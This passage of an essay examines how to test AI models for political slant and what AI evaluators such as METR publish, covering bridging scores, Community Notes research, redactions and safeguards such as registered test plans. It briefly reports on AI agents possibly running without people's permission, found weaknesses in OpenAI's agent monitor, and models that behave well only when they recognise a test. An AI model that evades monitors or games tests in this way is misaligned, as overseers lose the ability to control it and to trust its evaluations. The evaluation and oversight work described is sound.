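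The argument from honesty is better, but it covers only questions with factual answers, so it can't explain why models lean left on the death penalty. Accuracy doesn't always favour the left, as the economists' view of rent control shows. Hagendorff also cites studies in which liberals were, on average, more reflective or flexible in their thinking than conservatives. Even if those findings are correct, they don't show that the liberal answer to a particular question is right.

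The user ratings also count against Hagendorff's view, because people saw Google's models as nearly neutral. If the lean were inevitable, those models should be less harmless or less honest than the others. There is no obvious sign that they are, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did not test this, so Hagendorff could still be right.

Hagendorff is right that evaluators shouldn't penalise a model for stating a well-established fact that one party dislikes. They can avoid this by scoring factual questions for accuracy and using measures of balance only for questions about values. The parties would still argue about which questions are factual and which are about values.

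### Bridging

If an evaluator asks people to rate answers and simply counts votes, the side with more raters will win. Bridging avoids this by rewarding agreement among people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users rate each other's corrections.

The basic formula predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

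predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

- μ is a baseline that applies to all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, which is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the viewpoint term, which is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

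X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Its algorithm fits values to everyone's ratings, and people who tend to disagree end up with opposite viewpoint numbers. X then publishes a note if its note term reaches a threshold, typically about 0.4.

Suppose 90 left-leaning users (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 10 right-leaning users (*f*ᵤ = +1) rate two notes. For simplicity, the baseline is 0.4 and all the rater terms are zero.

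| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning users who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Simple vote | 90% | 81% |
| Viewpoint of the note (*f*ₙ) | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| Note term (*i*ₙ) | 0.10 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning users and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches how they voted. Note A wins the simple vote, but only left-leaning users support it. The viewpoint term accounts for this split, so Note A's own term is low. X would publish only Note B. The real algorithm has to estimate all the numbers at once, and it limits extreme values so that a few ratings can't have too much influence.

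An evaluator could apply bridging to a model's answers instead of notes, asking raters whether each answer is fair. The party with more raters would have no advantage. But bridging measures agreement, so a correct answer that one party rejects would score low, and a vague answer might score high.

It also requires a lot of ratings. R Street (2026), a free-market think tank, calculated that Community Notes needed 908 ratings for each successful note written by a person and 304 for each one written by AI. Raters most often criticised the AI notes as unnecessary but praised their neutral tone.

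### Do people trust the notes?

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. They randomly assigned people to see the misleading posts with no fact-check, a short flag from expert fact-checkers, a short flag from other users, or a real community note that explained the problem. People who saw fact-checks rated how trustworthy the fact-checks were, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

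The notes averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the experts' flags and 0.57 for the users' flags. People did not trust ordinary users more than experts when neither gave reasons, so the explanations probably made the difference. No group in the experiment saw explanations written by experts, so we can't tell whether those would have done even better.

The notes did not close the gap between the parties. Biden supporters gave them 0.68 and Trump supporters 0.58. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust among both groups, but the gain was smallest, at 2.3 percentage points, among Trump supporters looking at misleading posts that favoured their own side. An evaluator should explain its verdicts, but explanations alone may not win over the side that a verdict hurts.

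### Does a fair process have to give equal results?

In their study of Community Notes, Renault and colleagues found that notes rated helpful appeared on 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans (13,658) as by Democrats (5,911). These notes came from a pool of 218,382 proposed notes. (Indicator's summary gave 281,382, apparently by swapping two digits.) The difference was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 64%. Two simpler ways of working out users' politics gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

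An unbiased system can produce a ratio far from 1, as Mosleh and colleagues argued, though some people would consider any such ratio unfair. In the following invented example, a system catches half of all misleading posts and wrongly flags 2% of accurate ones, whichever party they come from.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misleading posts | 200 | 100 |
| Misleading posts flagged | 100 | 50 |
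| Accurate posts wrongly flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 116 | 68 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 14% | 26% |

Party A can complain that it gets 1.7 times as many flags, and Party B that a flag on one of its posts is almost twice as likely to be a mistake. Both complaints are true, even though the system applies the same standard to every post. It could equalise the number of flags only by applying different standards to the two parties' posts.

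A fair process can give unequal results, but unequal results don't show that the process is fair, so evaluators need to check the process separately. One way is to show raters the same answer with the parties' names swapped and see whether their ratings change. Another is to include answers that people from both parties have already agreed are slanted, and check whether raters notice left-wing and right-wing slant equally often.

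The same principle applies when the results suit the other party. Community Notes produced a finding that embarrasses Republicans, and user ratings of AI models produced one that supports a Republican complaint. Both findings depended on agreement across party lines, so someone who accepts only the one that helps their own party needs a better reason than that it helps their party.

### What a jointly designed test would need

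Opponents could design a slant test together, as in an adversarial collaboration. They would have to agree on three things before anyone saw the results.

The two sides would first need to agree on the questions. Each side could write half of them and challenge a limited number of the other side's. They would decide together which questions have factual answers, and what those answers are. The evaluator would then ask each question in several wordings and languages and report how much the results varied. The test should include ordinary requests, such as help with an essay, as well as direct questions about politics.

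The test would also need raters from both parties, either in equal numbers or with a bridging formula to correct for unequal ones. The raters shouldn't know which company made the model, since the ChatGPT experiment showed that information about a company's politics can change how people respond to its product. AI graders could do most of the grading if the evaluator regularly compared their scores with those of Democrats and Republicans separately, because a grader that matched the average person could still be consistently closer to one party.

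People would probably argue most about the pass marks. Suppose raters score answers from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right), and three imaginary models get these averages.

| Model | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Y | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Z | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Each party thinks Model X is biased against it, as the hostile media effect would predict. Both parties agree that Model Y leans left. Only Republicans see a lean in Model Z, perhaps because they are oversensitive or because Democrats don't notice a slant they agree with.

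A rule based on the overall average would treat Y and Z alike. A rule that failed a model only if both parties saw a clear slant in the same direction would fail Y and pass the other two. A rule that failed a model if either party saw a clear slant would fail all three, and partisans could make any model fail by giving it extreme ratings.

The second rule seems best for a public verdict, because neither party could fail a model alone. But it would miss a real slant that one party didn't notice, so the evaluator should also report each party's ratings. Republicans who had already seen Model Z's scores would probably reject this rule, and Democrats would reject it if the model leaned the other way. The two parties are more likely to agree on a rule before either knows which models would fail.

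## What should an evaluator publish?

Agreeing on questions and pass marks in advance helps only if people can later see that the evaluator kept to the agreement. Different documents let them check different parts of the work.

### What each disclosure lets people check

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can then check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, including prompts and scoring rules | Whether the test measures what the headline claims | Whether the evaluator followed them |
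| Test items | Whether the tasks are fair, and whether someone else gets similar results | How the model behaves on other tasks |
| Raw results, such as transcripts | Whether the scores are right | Whether the evaluator left out some runs |
| Funders and terms with the developer | Who could punish the evaluator for a harsh verdict | Whether anyone tried to |
| Staff interests | Who might gain from the verdict | Whether this influenced anyone |
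| Disagreements among staff | How firm the conclusion is | Who is right |
| Corrections | How often the evaluator makes mistakes, and in whose favour | Mistakes nobody has found |

Even a simple label showing whether the developer was involved can be informative. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement. The 12 partnerships all concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three reports concern Chinese models. A reader can see from this that every listed report on an American model depended on the developer's cooperation.

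In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish much more than verdicts. Cotra says outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and developers can get away with choosing the friendly one.

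METR doesn't fully meet this standard. Its report on the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had an appendix on methods, but Cotra notes that METR did not share its prompts or code.

### Reasons for secrecy

If a model was trained on the test items, a high score may show only that it remembers them. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Leaked items could do more damage to a test of deception, because a model that recognised the test might behave well only while taking it.

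Other findings could help attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities could have helped someone evade the monitoring.

Developers also want to keep information from their rivals. Anthropic gives both reasons for withholding evidence, and mentions computing power and training methods as commercially sensitive. These are legitimate concerns, but developers can use the same rules to hide facts that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether it contains sensitive information or embarrassing facts.

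An evaluator that holds developers' secrets can leak them. In February, METR (2026) said it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames to discuss unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Disclosing the incidents was good practice, but it also gave developers an argument for sharing less.

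### What METR could tell the public

METR's agreements with developers in 2026 show how much the terms of access affect what readers learn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

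Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve the report itself.

METR openly acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without any announcement. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said its work depends on good relationships with them.

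The right to leave unannounced is probably the most serious of these problems. Suppose six companies join such a project, and the two with the worst safeguards leave. The public report could be accurate about the remaining four and still make the industry look safer than it is. Nothing in METR's report suggests this happened, but a reader can't rule it out.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also varied in scope. For its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version and described what Anthropic had removed for the public. In May, METR (2026) noted that another Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Both could be described as "METR reviewed the report", although they offered different assurance.

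In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. The summary was based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests over ten working days. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's internal report alone. The table compares the terms of these two publications with those of the Frontier Risk Report and the November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

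| METR publication | What a company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Remove its non-public information or leave unannounced | Which redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit the text | That METR had approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing and its comments had led only to minor changes |
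| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Which important evidence METR could and could not discuss |

### The redacted assessment

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for the November assessment. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

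Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

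A sceptical reader can still check some of the reasoning. In METR's main benchmark analysis, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The reader can see from this range that the public evidence for "twice as fast" is fairly weak and that METR must have relied on other evidence too.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed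 the company's early warning threshold. These unwelcome findings appeared in the review even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it.

Outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports a doubling, or METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers need this analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

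These gaps will probably make different readers suspicious for different reasons. A Republican who thinks Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers to win regulation may suspect that the hidden evidence is weak, while a Democrat who distrusts AI companies may suspect that it is more alarming than METR could admit. The published text doesn't contain enough to rule out either suspicion.

The redactions are now in dispute in Britain. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in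 a letter with the same title, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

### A testing framework nobody could read

Governments also withhold information about testing. CBS News reported on 10 September 2026 that the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models, which it had finalised in August. It may have released it since.

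Some parts of an evaluation may need to stay secret, particularly tasks that test hacking skills. But unless the public can read the rules, it can't tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one, or whether the government treated two companies alike. This matters more now that CAISI has mostly stopped publishing its evaluations. The White House could publish the procedure, the pass marks and the names of the officials who decide, and still keep the tasks secret.

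### When critics use the disclosures

Publishing information also gives an evaluator's opponents material to use against it. In October 2026 several media outlets used the voluntarily published accounts of Faktoje, an independent fact-checker in Albania, to question its funding, financial management and independence. *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), a statement by the European fact-checking network EFCSN, describes the articles as part of a coordinated campaign that left out important context. Faktoje connects the attacks to its work with Meta, which included checking misleading claims about protesters.

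Faktoje belongs to the network, so this is one side's account. The statement doesn't name the outlets or answer their financial claims in detail, and some of their questions may have been fair. EFCSN reports similar attacks across Europe and complains that the attackers rarely disclose who pays them. It still promises that its members will keep publishing their funding, because the public has a right to know.

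That seems the right decision for AI evaluators too. Critics can use a donor's name whenever they learn it, and an evaluator that hid the name also has to explain why, as Epoch AI did after the FrontierMath dispute. Publishing the amounts can sometimes help the evaluator. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026. If critics objected to a donor who had promised $1 million, METR could answer that the gift was about 1.4% of the total. But METR names its donors without giving amounts, so readers can't make this calculation.

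### Does openness raise trust?

Experiments on openness have found mixed and mostly small effects on trust. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak effect in both countries and sometimes reduced trust in government, particularly in South Korea.

Research on trust in science is somewhat more encouraging. Tom Rosman and colleagues found in *Open science and public trust in science* (2022) that Germans tended to trust research more when scientists published their data, materials and code, though the results were less consistent in their experiment than in their survey. They found no evidence that openness made up for the trust lost when a company had paid for the research. An evaluator paid by a developer should therefore not expect to regain that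 trust by publishing its code.

An explanation may affect people who dislike a verdict differently from everyone else. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied students whose grades came from other students and were adjusted by an algorithm. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. Adding the raw grades and the details of the adjustments removed that benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to their trust.

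A party that dislikes an evaluator's finding is in a similar position to the disappointed students. The evaluator could give the public a short explanation and put the full data in an appendix for specialists. Leaving out the data for fear of lowering trust would be wrong, since specialists need them to find mistakes.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found a small loss of trust when they told people that a figure was uncertain, mostly when they did so in words rather than with a numerical range. METR used a numerical range, 1.3 to 3.

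Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator might also feel freer to be lenient after disclosing its ties to a developer, so disclosure can't replace rules against such ties.

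None of these experiments compared Democrats with Republicans or tested an AI evaluator. They are better evidence that publishing will expose errors than that it will make an evaluator popular.

### Registering the test plan

An evaluator can reduce the conflict between secrecy and openness by posting a dated plan on a public register before it knows the results. The plan would state how many times the evaluator will run each task, how it will score the answers and which results would lead to which verdict. The tasks could stay secret, and readers could later see whether the evaluator had changed its pass mark after seeing which company failed.

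Medical trials provide some evidence that registering outcomes in advance makes a difference. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 found one. The treatments and other things also changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the difference.

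The evaluator would have to register every test. Otherwise, it could run five and publish only the one it liked. Registration also suits routine tests better than investigations. Cotra wants evaluators to look for evidence in creative ways, and nobody can plan all of that in advance. An investigator could still publish a dated record of each change of plan and the reason for it.

### Sealing the test items

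An evaluator can prove that it didn't change its secret questions by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and it is practically impossible to make another file that gives the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the file after it has stopped using the questions. Anyone can then recompute the string and check whether it matches. The evaluator should add random text to the file before computing the string, so that nobody can find the questions by guessing them and comparing strings.

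Sealing shows that the questions stayed the same, not that they were fair. Reviewers can check that by opening a random sample. If 10% of the questions in a large test are unfair, a sample of *n* questions will include at least one of them with probability:

1 − 0.9^*n*

That is about 65% for 10 questions and 96% for 30. The evaluator would then have to replace the opened questions, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

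The developer may also see the questions long before the public does, because its computers usually run the model during the test. The evaluator would need a written agreement that the developer will not store the questions or train on them. For the most sensitive tests, it would be safer to run the model on computers the developer can't monitor.

### Reviewers from both parties

Some evidence can't be made public even years later. Each party's leaders in Congress could choose a technically qualified reviewer, who would read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers would publish a short joint statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, or separate statements if they disagreed. American courts similarly let outside lawyers and experts in trade secret disputes read documents that a rival company's managers may not see.

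Byrne's request would test a version of this arrangement, since Commons committees have members from several parties. But each additional reader raises the risk of a leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the material, a rate invented for illustration, the risk would be about 4% with two reviewers and about 20% with a committee of 11. The difference suggests why a developer might accept two reviewers but refuse a whole committee.

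A partisan reviewer could also misrepresent the evidence, and the public couldn't check who was right. The agreement should let each reviewer identify a disputed passage and ask a neutral expert to read it. A Democrat and a Republican who reached the same conclusion would be more persuasive than either alone.

### A public log of errors

The Congressional Budget Office publishes regular reports on the accuracy of its forecasts. An AI evaluator could keep a log of every mistake it finds in its published work, with the date, the cause and the effect on the verdict. It should also record whether each mistake made the model look better or worse.

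A published log of mistakes, showing which side each one favoured, would let readers look for bias as well as carelessness. If mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, at least nine out of ten mistakes would favour the same side only about 2% of the time. A log that lopsided would be good evidence that something was wrong with the evaluator's methods, even if every mistake was honest. But an evaluator that looked harder for mistakes in its harsh verdicts would get the same pattern, so it should check all its reports equally.

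### A fixed release date

Officials can sometimes weaken a report by delaying it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its jobs reports well in advance, so a politically convenient delay is easy to notice. In August 2025, even the figures that led President Trump to fire the bureau's commissioner came out on the planned day. A schedule can still fail if funding lapses. The government shutdown that autumn delayed the September 2025 jobs report until 20 November, about seven weeks late.

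An evaluator can't schedule a year of reports in advance, because it doesn't know when developers will finish their models. It could instead promise to publish each report a fixed time after testing ends, such as 60 days. The developer and the government could use that time to point out dangerous details or trade secrets. If they still disagreed with the evaluator on the last day, it would publish the report with the disputed passages blacked out and name whoever had requested each redaction.

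A fixed period would also help the evaluator answer accusations about timing. If a report that embarrassed one party's favoured company came out a week before an election, the evaluator could show that the date followed from a rule it had announced long before.
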